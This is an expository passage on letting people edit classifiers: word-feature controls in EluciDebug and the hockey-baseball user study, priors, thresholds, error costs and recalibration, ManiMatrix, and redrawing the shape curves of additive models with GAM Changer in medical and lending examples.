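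Settles also tested this rule on hockey and baseball messages from the 20 Newsgroups collection. With ten words for each sport and no labelled messages, the classifier was 90.5% accurate, and it reached 96.9% when it also learned from unlabelled messages. These results are close to a best case, because the program that picked the words had access to all the correct labels. Still, the test shows that adding to p can work when every F is zero.

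The exact size of the addition seemed to matter little. In tests on four collections of documents, accuracy was fairly stable for any value below about 100. If the same is true of EluciDebug, people gain more from choosing good words than from setting each bar precisely.

Word labels can still unbalance a classifier. In a trial of DUALIST, one of five users gave 71% of his word labels to a single class, university course pages, including labels for words such as "instructor" that also fit other pages. The classifier then became too biased towards that class. In the hockey example, the classifier is biased against the edited class when a message lacks the edited word, so uneven edits can make it predict a class too often or too rarely.

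### Thirty minutes with hockey and baseball

To test whether people could use these controls well, Kulesza and colleagues chose 77 participants who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used the version that accepted only labels.

Everyone had a short tutorial on how to use the program, but not on how it made predictions, and three minutes of practice with messages about outer space and medicine. They then had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions for messages about hockey and baseball as accurate as they could.

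The people with the full version used the word controls heavily. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted importance 18.3 times. They removed 7.4 of the program's ten starting words, so they were largely building their own list. They labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the label-only group, and opened about half as many messages as that group did.

| Average result | Full version | Labels only |
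|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

An action here means labelling a message or adding, removing or adjusting a word. On average, each action by someone with the full version improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by someone in the label-only group. This average tends to be higher for a group that takes fewer actions, because the first few corrections usually help most. The researchers also compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, which avoids this problem, and the label-only group's classifiers were never better.

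Actions don't all take the same time, though. The label-only group labelled a message about every ten seconds. The other group's averages add up to about 108 actions in half an hour, or one every 17 seconds. Settles found the reverse with DUALIST, whose users took 3.2 seconds to label a word and 10.8 to label a document. His program suggested most of the words, while people using EluciDebug had to find or think of theirs. He also tested members of his own research group, who were probably quicker than most people.

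Because both groups in the 2015 experiment had 30 minutes, the fairer comparison is between their final F1 scores, 0.85 with the full version and 0.77 with the label-only version. This advantage can't be attributed to dragging bars alone. People added words almost twice as often as they adjusted a word's importance, and the experiment did not test the two separately. The word lists also differed. The label-only classifier always used ten words, which the program chose again after every label, while people with the full version could use as many as they liked.

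People with the full version rated it more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3. The researchers found no evidence that it felt like more work, and one person in the label-only group said the 30 minutes felt long.

### When the classifiers used every word

The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues removed the limit on words. After the experiment, they trained a new classifier for each person, using all the words in the messages that person had labelled, as is common in text classification. The label-only group's classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.94, and the full-version group's averaged 0.87.

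These new classifiers learned only from labels and ignored every word that anyone had added, removed or adjusted. The comparison is therefore between 182 labels and 47, so it's not surprising that the classifiers trained on more labels did better. It is still a fair test of how people used their half hour. People who only labelled messages produced a better training set than people who divided the time between labels and words.

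The classifiers that people had edited scored 0.85 on average. When the researchers discarded the edits and trained classifiers on the same people's 47 labels with every word available, the average was 0.87. The paper doesn't test whether this small difference could be due to chance, but the edits brought no visible advantage over a standard classifier trained on the same labels. Later studies have also raised doubts about feature edits.

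The experiment suited labelling because unlabelled messages were plentiful and most people can tell a hockey post from a baseball post in seconds. Alice, who had only a few messages from Bob, would not have 182 examples to label. Her situation would resemble the first ten actions of the experiment, when the classifiers in the full version improved quickly. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that feature feedback helps most when examples are scarce or hard to label, and that a mixture may be best when labelling is easy.

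Interfaces may need to be designed to encourage people to combine word feedback with labelling. Three people with the full version labelled no messages, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. The researchers suspect that the word controls drew people away from labelling. DUALIST's users seem to have balanced the two more easily. They worked mostly on words for the first three minutes of a six-minute session, then more on documents. In 13 of 15 trials, the version with both kinds of feedback produced better results than labels alone.

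A classifier that uses every word has a higher F1 score, but its word list is too long to read through. That might be fine for someone who just wants the mail sorted, but not for someone who needs to see why a message was misfiled.

### What people understood, and what they missed

After the half hour, everyone took a test of their mental models of the program. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis, which were supposedly all that the program had learned from. They then predicted where it would put 12 new messages and explained why. A researcher who didn't know which version each person had used marked only the explanations, because people could pick the right folder by guessing.

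The people with the full version scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% more than the label-only group. Both groups did well when an obvious word decided the answer. Most of the gap came from questions about words that happened to occur in the training messages but had no natural link to a sport. On those questions, the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the label-only group 2.8. Knowing that a classifier may rely on such words is useful because people would want to remove them.

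However, the gap may overstate what people had learned. During the test, only the full-version group had a sheet like the "Important words" panel, so they could look up some of the words that the other group had to work out from the three messages. The test shows that people could read the display and apply it to a new topic, but it is weaker evidence of what they would remember without it.

Neither group understood the role of folder size. On questions about it, the label-only group averaged 0.6 out of 8, and the full-version group's average of 1.8 was not clearly better. Most people in each group got none right, although the full version showed folder size in the "Why" panel for every selected message. Kulesza and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bar graph was unclear or people had simply ignored it. It may not have helped that each folder began with five messages, so the graph initially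 showed no difference. People could also change the bars only by labelling more messages, not by dragging them.

This gap in understanding can make people edit the wrong thing. The edit moved the message with "player" and "ice" to hockey with a probability of 53.5%, a figure that assumed folders of equal size. If the baseball folder held twice as many messages and the word probabilities stayed the same, the probability of hockey would be only 36.6%, and the message would go back to baseball. A message with none of the listed words would also go to baseball, with a confidence of 67%, only because that folder was larger.

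A person who didn't know about folder size would probably conclude that she hadn't raised "ice" far enough. She could drag the bar higher until the message changed folders, which would further weaken "goal" and "player" as signs of hockey. Labelling more hockey messages would address the actual cause, but nothing about the bar for "ice" would lead her to try it.

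## Can people edit a classifier's confidence?

EluciDebug shows its confidence in each prediction, but people can't edit it. It isn't obvious how the program should respond if they could. Suppose it is 70% confident that a message is about hockey, and a user changes that to 90%. Many combinations of word bars and folder sizes would produce 90% for that message, and each would affect other messages differently. If the program changed only the displayed figure, the next similar message would get 70% again.

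Confidence is an output of the model, so an interface can only let people edit what produces it or what the program does with it. A classifier with two classes has four main controls. In the formulas below, p is the probability of one class, such as hockey or heart disease, and the odds are p / (1 − p).

| Control | Formula | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds) | changes | may change |
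| Threshold, t | choose the class if p ≥ t | stays the same | may change |
| Error costs | t = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss) | stays the same | may change |
| Recalibration | new odds = eᶜ × pᵃ / (1 − p)ᵇ | changes | may change |

### Changing the prior

The *prior* is the probability of a class before the program looks at any words. In EluciDebug, it comes from the folder sizes. A slider for the prior would suit a fan who knows that the play-offs have started and that four out of five new messages will be about hockey.

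The message containing "player" and "ice" had a 41.7% probability of being about hockey, or odds of 10 to 14, before the fan edited anything. Moving the prior from 50:50 to 80:20 multiplies the odds by 4, to 40 to 14, which raises the probability to 40/54, or 74.1%. The same edit multiplies every other message's odds by 4, so the messages' ranking by probability of being about hockey stays the same. Dragging the bar for "ice", by contrast, moved some messages towards hockey and others away from it.

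Elkan proves in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that this correction is right when only the mix of classes has changed. If hockey posts also use different words during the play-offs, a new prior won't account for that.

A slider for the prior would help someone who keeps raising a word's bar to fix an error that actually comes from the size of the baseball folder. It would help less with long messages because, as Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) point out in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, the combined evidence of the words tends to outweigh the prior.

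### Thresholds and the costs of errors

With a threshold of 50%, the program picks the more probable class. That makes sense when both kinds of error are equally bad, but often one is worse.

Suppose a classifier screens patients for heart disease. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test and has a loss of 1, while a miss has a loss of 9. If p is the probability that a patient has heart disease, the expected loss is (1 − p) × 1 for flagging her and p × 9 for not flagging her. The two are equal when p = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the classifier should flag anyone with a probability of at least 10%. For a patient at 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 if she is flagged and 1.8 if she isn't. The classifier flags her even though it gives her an 80% chance of being healthy. An interface that labelled her "high risk, 20% confidence" would look broken, so it should display the threshold next to the probability.

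Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 90 give the same threshold as costs of 1 and 9. With two classes, changing the prior can have the same effect on decisions as changing the threshold. Moving the prior from 50:50 to 80:20 in favor of hockey sorts messages the same way as lowering the threshold for hockey from 50% to 20%. Someone who hates missing hockey messages could use either control. But if she moves the prior when the mix of messages hasn't changed, the program will display inflated probabilities for hockey.

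A single threshold is also suitable only if the stakes are the same in every case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least about 4%. A slider that sets one threshold for all payments would be wrong for most of them.

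The cost formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. The What-If Tool, described by Wexler and colleagues, does not rely on this. The user sets the ratio of the two costs, and the tool finds the threshold that works best on the loaded data. It can also set a separate threshold for each group of people. In their income example, predicting a high income for similar shares of men and women required a higher threshold for men than for women.

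Many people would find it easier to think about errors than about costs. *PreCall* (2019) presents an interface for a classifier that detects damaging edits to Wikipedia. Moving the threshold slider immediately updates a chart of precision, recall and false-positive rate, and people can also drag one of those measures to see how the other two change. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) proposes repeatedly asking people which of two tables of errors they prefer, and using binary search to find how they trade one kind of error against the other.

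### Editing the table of errors

With more than two classes, people have many more costs to set. A six-class problem has 36, including six for correct answers. *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) presents ManiMatrix, which lets people edit the errors and calculates the costs itself.

The screen shows a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. A cell might show that the classifier labelled six cloudy days as rainy. Users can click the down arrow on that cell to ask for one fewer such error, or the up arrow to ask for one more.

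Behind the table, ManiMatrix calculates the risk of giving a case the label j:

Risk(j) = sum over all classes i of p(i) × Cost(i, j)

Here p(i) is the probability that the true class is i, and Cost(i, j) is the cost of labelling a case of class i as j. The program picks the label with the lowest risk. With two classes, this rule gives the same threshold as before.

Suppose a day has a 50% probability of being rainy, 40% cloudy and 10% sunny. If every error has a penalty of 1, "rainy" has a risk of 0.5 and "cloudy" a risk of 0.6, so the program chooses "rainy". If the penalty for calling a cloudy day rainy rises to 2, the risk of "rainy" rises to 0.9 and the program chooses "cloudy". Some of the days whose label switches to "cloudy" will be rainy, so reducing one kind of error can increase another.

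Each click starts the following calculation:

1. For every case, the program converts the risks into shares that add up to 1, with the largest share for the label with the lowest risk. The share for label j is exp(−Risk(j)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all labels.
2. It sets a target for these shares. After an up click on the cell for true class i and predicted class j, cases of class i get a target of 1 for label j and 0 for the rest. After a down click, their target for j is 0 and the other targets equal the current shares. All other cases keep their current shares as targets, which discourages unnecessary changes.
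3. It measures the gap between targets and current shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and calculates which changes to the costs would shrink it.
4. It uses a binary search to find how far to move the costs in that direction so that the clicked cell changes by exactly one. If no step does this, it reports that the request isn't feasible.

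People can also lock a cell in a preferred direction, which influences the third step but isn't a strict requirement. These edits change how ManiMatrix turns probabilities into labels, but not the model or its probabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ManiMatrix with 16 researchers, interns and software developers, all of whom had worked on at least one machine learning project. The participants also used a comparison interface where they typed costs into a table. They worked on a three-class problem with newsgroup posts and a six-class problem with images. In some tasks they had to match a given table of errors, and in others, raise or lower certain cells as much as they could.

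| Average per task | ManiMatrix | Typing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 103.7 seconds | 141.8 seconds |
| Improvement towards the goal, as a share of cases | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Operations | 87.9 | 13.6 |
| Uses of undo | 7.0 | 2.9 |

The larger problem slowed people down significantly when they typed costs, but not when they used ManiMatrix. Undo was important because an up click doesn't necessarily reverse a down click. The program looks for the smallest overall change each time, which may not restore the original table. People made about five infeasible requests per task and sometimes finished with a worse table than one they had earlier.

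The 14.4% improvement measures progress towards a goal, not a gain in accuracy. The researchers set that goal, so the study doesn't show whether people know which errors they want to avoid. It also doesn't show how the edited classifiers would handle new cases. To limit overfitting, ManiMatrix predicts each case with a model trained on all the others. But a person who makes 88 changes is still fitting the costs to one set of cases, and the researchers measured the improvement on those same cases.

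A later version, described in *Performance and Preferences* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2012), does change the model. Clicks on the same kind of table adjust the model's training settings, so its scores change as well as its decisions. On held-out data from three standard datasets, this method reached accuracies of 92.6%, 86.9% and 82.5%, compared with 91.6%, 86.3% and 82.2% for an exhaustive search of the settings. The program could respond at interactive speed with up to about 3,000 cases.

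### Why confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't

With naive Bayes, an edit may increase confidence only by making the program count the same evidence twice. EluciDebug marks the increase with a green arrow and a message such as "Confidence increased by 9%", which can look like a reward for a good edit.

Suppose "stanley" is four times as likely in hockey messages as in baseball messages, and the folders are equal in size. A message containing "stanley" and no other listed word then has an 80% probability of being about hockey. The fan adds "cup", which appears only next to "stanley" and is also four times as likely in hockey messages. The program multiplies the two factors, so the odds for a message with both words rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probability rises from 80% to 94.1%. But the share of these messages that are about hockey is still 80%. The program was already putting all of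 them in the hockey folder, so the edit raises its confidence in every one, including the wrong ones, without correcting any.

Double counting can also cause errors. Rennie and colleagues describe a program that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. Every mention of San Francisco counts twice, once for each word, so the program classifies a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times as being about San Francisco.

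The distortion can be very large. In a collection of news stories, about one in 230 training documents was about barley. Yet in one test the classifier made fewer errors when the researchers set the prior odds at about 10⁴¹ to 1 against barley. Those odds are absurd as an estimate of how common barley stories are, and they helped only because they offset the exaggerated evidence from the words. Nobody would find them with a slider marked from 0% to 100%.

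Elkan notes that naive Bayes probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases in the right order. He therefore recommends finding the threshold by experiment instead of calculating it directly from the costs. In the screening example, the best threshold for real patients could be far from 10%.

### Recalibrating the figures

*Recalibration* adjusts the probabilities themselves so that they match how often the model is right. About 80% of the messages that the model gives an 80% probability of being about hockey should be about hockey. The formula in the first table is for beta calibration, which has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c. If a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. The odds for the message with "stanley" and "cup" then go from 16 to 1 back to 4 to 1, or 80%.

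But the same curve would also lower the confidence for a message with one equally strong word from 80% to 67%, even though that word wasn't counted twice. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) addresses this by using a tree to fit different corrections to different groups of cases. With naive Bayes, this approach never had a higher error than Platt scaling, a common method that fits a single curve.

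It makes more sense for an interface to let a person choose the labelled examples, and have the program fit the calibration curve to them, than to let her drag the curve herself. If she dragged it by eye, she would just be choosing how confident the program should look. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) tested a naive Bayes model on diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease datasets, and beta calibration improved the probabilities on all three.

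An editable classifier would need to refit the calibration curve after each substantial edit, because adding the word "cup" changes what a displayed 94% means. Refitting needs a fair number of labelled examples that the person hasn't used for editing, but EluciDebug starts with ten in total. *Calibrate* (2022) describes an interactive display for checking whether probabilities match results within a chosen class or group of cases. Experts told the display's designers that they also check how many predictions lie behind each part of the graph, since a few cases can make a model look badly calibrated by chance.

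### Do people want to set the threshold?

A classifier often needs some adjustment when it is used in a new place. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a program that reads microscope slides for HER2, a protein that helps determine breast cancer treatment. Its threshold of 0.27 came from one collection of slides, but a model's probabilities can shift at another laboratory. That laboratory can fit a new threshold to its own confirmed cases or, if it has none, standardise the scores using its recent slides.

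If users can move the threshold, testing a classifier at only one threshold isn't enough. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating a classifier's probabilities across a range of thresholds and base rates. They found that evaluations in papers at major machine learning conferences mostly use a fixed threshold or only the top-ranked cases.

Professionals may still prefer not to adjust the confidence threshold themselves. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep with help from a neural network. The researchers had set a low threshold of 0.11 so that the network would miss few events. Three specialists were content with this threshold, four wanted it higher and one wanted it lower. One of the four preferred adding a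 few missed events to deleting many false ones.

The results support the four who wanted a higher threshold. Raising it to 0.29 would have increased the network's F1 score against the specialists' combined judgement from 0.51 to 0.59, though this gain is probably overstated because the researchers chose 0.29 using the same recordings. Yet six of the eight opposed a slider. They liked seeing the network's confidence plotted over time, rating the plot 8.5 out of 10 for helpfulness.

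Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three tested presets. This would also limit differences between specialists' counts. Doctors use the number of disruptions per hour in diagnosis, and if each specialist set a different threshold with a free slider, the same patient's count could depend on who read the recording.

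## How can people redraw the curves of an additive model?

An additive model has a curve for every feature, and a person edits the model by redrawing a curve. A curve suits a feature like a patient's age, because the risk of dying from pneumonia hardly changes between 18 and 50 and then climbs steeply from the late sixties. A single bar, like the one the hockey program gives each word for each sport, couldn't show that pattern.

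The full name is *generalized additive model* (GAM). The model adds up one number for each feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ might be the patient's age. The *shape function* f₁ is the curve for age, and its height at 82 is the number added to an 82-year-old's score. β₀ is a starting score, the same for everyone. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which appear on the screen as heat maps.

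A common type of additive model is the *explainable boosting machine*, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. The program divides ages into ranges, or *bins*, and stores one number per bin, so the curve is a staircase. *SeqMaestro* (2026) presents software that fits such models to genetic sequences. Its models have ten features and no terms for pairs of features, so ten curves show everything each model does.

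### From a curve to a risk

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a patient dies, the score is in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. To turn it into a probability, the program calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a 50% risk of death. Suppose a pneumonia patient has a score of −2.0, or a risk of 11.9%, and that score includes −0.3 because she has asthma. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, her score rises to −1.7 and her risk to 15.4%. The deletion multiplies the odds of death by e^0.3, or 1.35, for every patient with asthma, but the change in probability depends on the patient's original risk. A 50% risk would rise to 57.4%, while a 1.8% risk would rise only to 2.4%.

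The doctor doesn't have to retrain the model, because she has changed one of the numbers it adds up. The next patient with asthma gets the new number, and the other curves stay as they were. In EluciDebug, raising "ice" weakened "goal" and "player" because the probabilities in a folder had to add up to 100%, but an additive model has no such constraint.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) also shift every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and let β₀ account for the overall death rate. Deleting a whole curve then leaves the average score unchanged, but redrawing part of one can change it. For example, a doctor who raises the scores of the oldest patients also raises the average a little.

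### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

The asthma example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting pneumonia deaths so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived.

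A program that learned rules from the data then produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admissions would send home people who needed care urgently. The neural networks had presumably learned it too. The researchers knew ways to correct that one error, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

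Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from that project and tested it on another 4,352. With ten pairs of features included, its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a person could delete or redraw. The model also predicted lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

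Testing on held-out data would not have exposed any of this, because the held-out patients had received the same care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is right for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment, but wrong for a doctor deciding whether to treat them. An edit can therefore improve a model for one purpose and make it worse for another.

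### Tools for redrawing

People used to have to write code to edit an additive model. GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets them do it in a web browser. The user picks a feature, draws a box around part of its curve and clicks on a tool to edit that part.

| Tool | What happens to the selected part of the curve |
|---|---|
| Drag | It moves up or down |
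| Interpolate | A straight line replaces it |
| Align | It becomes flat, at the height of its left end, its right end or its average |
| Make monotone | It only rises, or only falls, with as little change as possible |
| Delete | It becomes zero |

The monotone tool uses a method called isotonic regression. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and contain 100, 50 and 150 patients. To make the curve rise, the method merges the last two bins, where the score drops, and gives both the average score of their patients, (50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.35. The scores are now 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35. The third bin's score changed less than the second's because it has more patients. Interpolation would ignore the numbers of patients and set the middle bin to 0.25.

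GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, AUC and a table of errors as the user works. It can do this for all the cases, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for one group, such as women. It also ranks features by how much the people affected by an edit differ from the training data. For each feature, it compares the share of people in each bin and combines the differences into a single distance. If women make up 50% of all patients but 80% of those affected, the distance for gender is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, and gender will probably be near the top of the list.

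The interface records every edit in a history, with the time and a note that the user can expand to explain her reasons. She can return to any earlier version, and must review and confirm all her edits before saving the model.

### Two medical models

Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer on the same pneumonia data. One of them made the edits during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. They deleted the effect of asthma, so the model gave patients with asthma an average risk. Arguably the risk should be above average, but the team preferred a cautious edit.

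After age 100, the curve for age dropped so far that patients had about the same risk score as people 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, or there may have been too few of them to judge. Without good evidence that these patients were safer, the physicians didn't want to risk denying them care, so the team set their scores equal to those of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two of them. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The panel of related features showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, since women tend to live longer.

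The other problem was a sudden rise of 4.89% in the predicted probability of death between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. Caruana and colleagues had noticed a jump at the same age in 2015 but weren't sure of the cause. They thought that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an accident of the training data. Smoothing the curve makes sense either way if the model is to guide treatment, but if doctors do treat these patients differently, it also hides a sign that they may be getting worse care.

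The second model came from a large hospital and covered 26,564 children. It predicted which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had an AUC of 0.865. This time a physician made the edits, after discussing them with three researchers:

- Risk peaked at a temperature of 96°F (35.6°C), although a child at 95°F should be no safer. The physician drew a straight line through the peak.
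- Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, and used the monotone tool on several smaller ones at higher temperatures.
- Risk fell when breathing was extremely slow, and wobbled when it was fast. The physician flattened the first part and made the second monotone. A straight line would have removed a plateau that reflected milder illnesses such as asthma.
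- Risk fell again when blood pressure was very low. The physician held it at its higher level, although only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had the lowest readings and most of those readings were probably errors.

The physician feared that a child might die because one measurement fell into a dip in the risk curve. The physician also left alone a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressures, although those readings were also likely to be errors, because treating a healthy child seemed a smaller mistake than missing a sick one. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

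### Why overall accuracy barely moves

The age edit caused two more errors among the 28 patients it affected, lowering accuracy for that group by about seven percentage points. Across the full sample of 5,000 patients, those two errors lowered accuracy by only 0.0004. An edit to one end of one curve affects so few people that an average over everyone almost hides its effect, which is why GAM Changer also calculates accuracy for the selected cases alone.

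Accuracy also doesn't change unless an edit moves a patient across the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the patient whose risk rose from 11.9% to 15.4% stays in the low-risk class. A doctor's edit could raise the predicted risk of hundreds of patients like her without changing accuracy.

Even a clear change would be hard to interpret. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma did well because they received intensive care, so a model that stops predicting this will tend to fit the records less well. The sepsis records showed which children doctors had treated, but the physician was editing the curves to match the risk of sepsis itself, so the records can't be used to check whether those edits were right. Both teams also loaded patients from the training data into GAM Changer, so the figures on the screen did not come from held-out data.

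Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as a secondary measure, useful mainly for detecting edits that accidentally ruin the model. The better test is how an edited model performs in use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time, but had no data on patient outcomes when they published.

### Seven data scientists and one curve

To see whether GAM Changer would suit other fields, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the website of a popular software library for additive models. All had built such models at work. In sessions of about an hour, they edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan.

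All seven gave the program 7 out of 7 for enjoyment and an average of 6.14 for ease of use. They were volunteers who already liked additive models, and the researchers had given them a list of edits to try, so the ratings are weak evidence of what other users would think. The interviews are more informative. Most participants already changed their models indirectly, for example by dropping a feature whose curve looked wrong. Two who worked in finance had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and the explanations wouldn't make sense otherwise.

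Participants disagreed about the curve for debt-to-income ratio, the share of a person's income that goes toward paying debt. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, stayed level, and then fell between 8 and 40%. One suggested task was to raise the scores at the low end. Five participants thought the low scores there made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised them anyway. One wanted a curve that never rose, and the other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt."

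A third participant was uncomfortable making the change without asking a finance expert. A fourth kept the overall shape and smoothed only the small bumps, taking them for chance variation. So people who agreed on what the curve meant still edited it differently, partly because they disagreed about what a lender should reward. The history panel would record each person's reasons but can't show who was right.

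One participant preferred retraining a model over editing it by hand because they considered retraining more "objective". Another warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### When features overlap

Deleting the asthma term removes only that term's part of the pattern. Suppose the patient with asthma also has chronic lung disease, which lowers her score by another 0.2 for the same bad reason. After the doctor deletes the asthma term, the model still underestimates her risk. A term for a pair, such as asthma and age, would also remain. Doctors may overlook it because it is shown as a heat map, which is harder to read than a curve. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people answered questions more accurately when they saw separate curves for different conditions than when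 they saw heat maps.

Leaving asthma out of the training data makes the problem worse. The patients with asthma would still have survived more often than expected, and the model would link their higher survival to whatever else they had in common, such as wheezing or lung disease. The error would then be spread over several curves, with no "asthma" curve to edit. Caruana therefore advises people to keep a suspicious feature during training, let the model learn the bad pattern, and edit the curve afterwards. Retraining the other curves after an edit can bring the pattern back in the same way.

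Sometimes, though, an edit goes wrong because the other curves don't change. The participant who wanted a debt curve that never rose argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture the effect of inexperience with credit. They would if the model were retrained. But the accounts curve was fitted alongside the original debt curve, which already captured part of that effect. If someone raises the debt curve and leaves the accounts curve as it was, the model will probably be too optimistic about inexperienced borrowers. GAM Changer shows which features overlap with the selected cases, but the user has to decide whether their curves need editing too.

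### Choosing a model instead of redrawing one

One of the seven data scientists avoided hand edits by training many models with different settings and picking an accurate one whose curves looked sensible. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a systematic method. It relies on the fact that many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well. Researchers call this collection of models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

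Zhong and colleagues represent a model as a list of numbers, one for each step of each curve, so each possible model is a point in a space with many dimensions. They then look for all the points whose *loss*, the measure of error and complexity that training tries to minimise, is within a small margin of the best, typically 1%. The exact set has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with the largest ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, that fits inside it. This took about 13 seconds for a diabetes dataset with 768 people and six and a half minutes for one with 24,508 intensive-care patients.

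After that, editing is fast. The user draws the curve she wants, and the program looks for the nearest model within the ellipsoid:

minimise ‖ω − ω_requested‖² subject to (ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of numbers, ω_c is the centre of the ellipsoid and Q describes its shape. If the requested model is inside the ellipsoid, the user gets the curve she drew. Otherwise she gets the closest curve that still fits the data well.

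In the diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. When the researchers required that the curve never rise, the program found a suitable model in 0.04 seconds. They also asked it to remove the jump by raising the scores for blood pressures below 60. The requested curve was outside the set of suitable models, and the program took about 0.002 seconds to find the nearest one, which kept a small jump.

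The set can also show whether a bump in a curve reflects a real pattern. In the intensive-care model, the curve for a measure of lung function dropped suddenly at about 330. Of 10,000 models that the researchers drew from the set, 7,012 had the same drop, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at that point. The bin contained only three patients, about 0.012% of the total, so there was little evidence for which was right. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) approaches the same problem by estimating how uncertain each curve is.

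Zhong and colleagues point out that GAM Changer doesn't guarantee that an edited model will still perform well. Their method comes much closer to such a guarantee, but it measures performance by how well the model fits the data. If the records show strongly enough that patients with asthma survive, every model in the set will contain that pattern, and the program will pull a doctor's correction back towards it. Its adjustments to the other curves could also restore some of what she removed. Choosing from the set is therefore a good way to handle patients over 100, for whom there is little data. For asthma, the doctor needs to be able to edit by hand because she is deliberately overruling the data.

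The two approaches can work together. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends using GAM Changer to explore a set of good models, because people often can't say what they want from a model until they see one that lacks it.

Software can also choose which model to show each person. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people to act as managers of a bicycle rental company and draw conclusions from models of demand. The researchers had prepared 92 additive models with similar accuracy, which differed in their number of features, bins and feature pairs, and in whether some curves could only rise or only fall. For one group, a program used each person's responses to learn which model to show next. People in this group ended up with quite different models, so no single version suited everyone. However, they didn't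 reach significantly better conclusions than the control group, or find their models significantly easier to understand.

### Newer tools

Several recent tools help people compare models without editing them. *VAR* (2025) uses heat maps to show where near-equal models perform differently, and criticises programs such as GAM Changer for working with only one type of model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) offers a dashboard for models built by automated training software, with a table of each model's three most important features.

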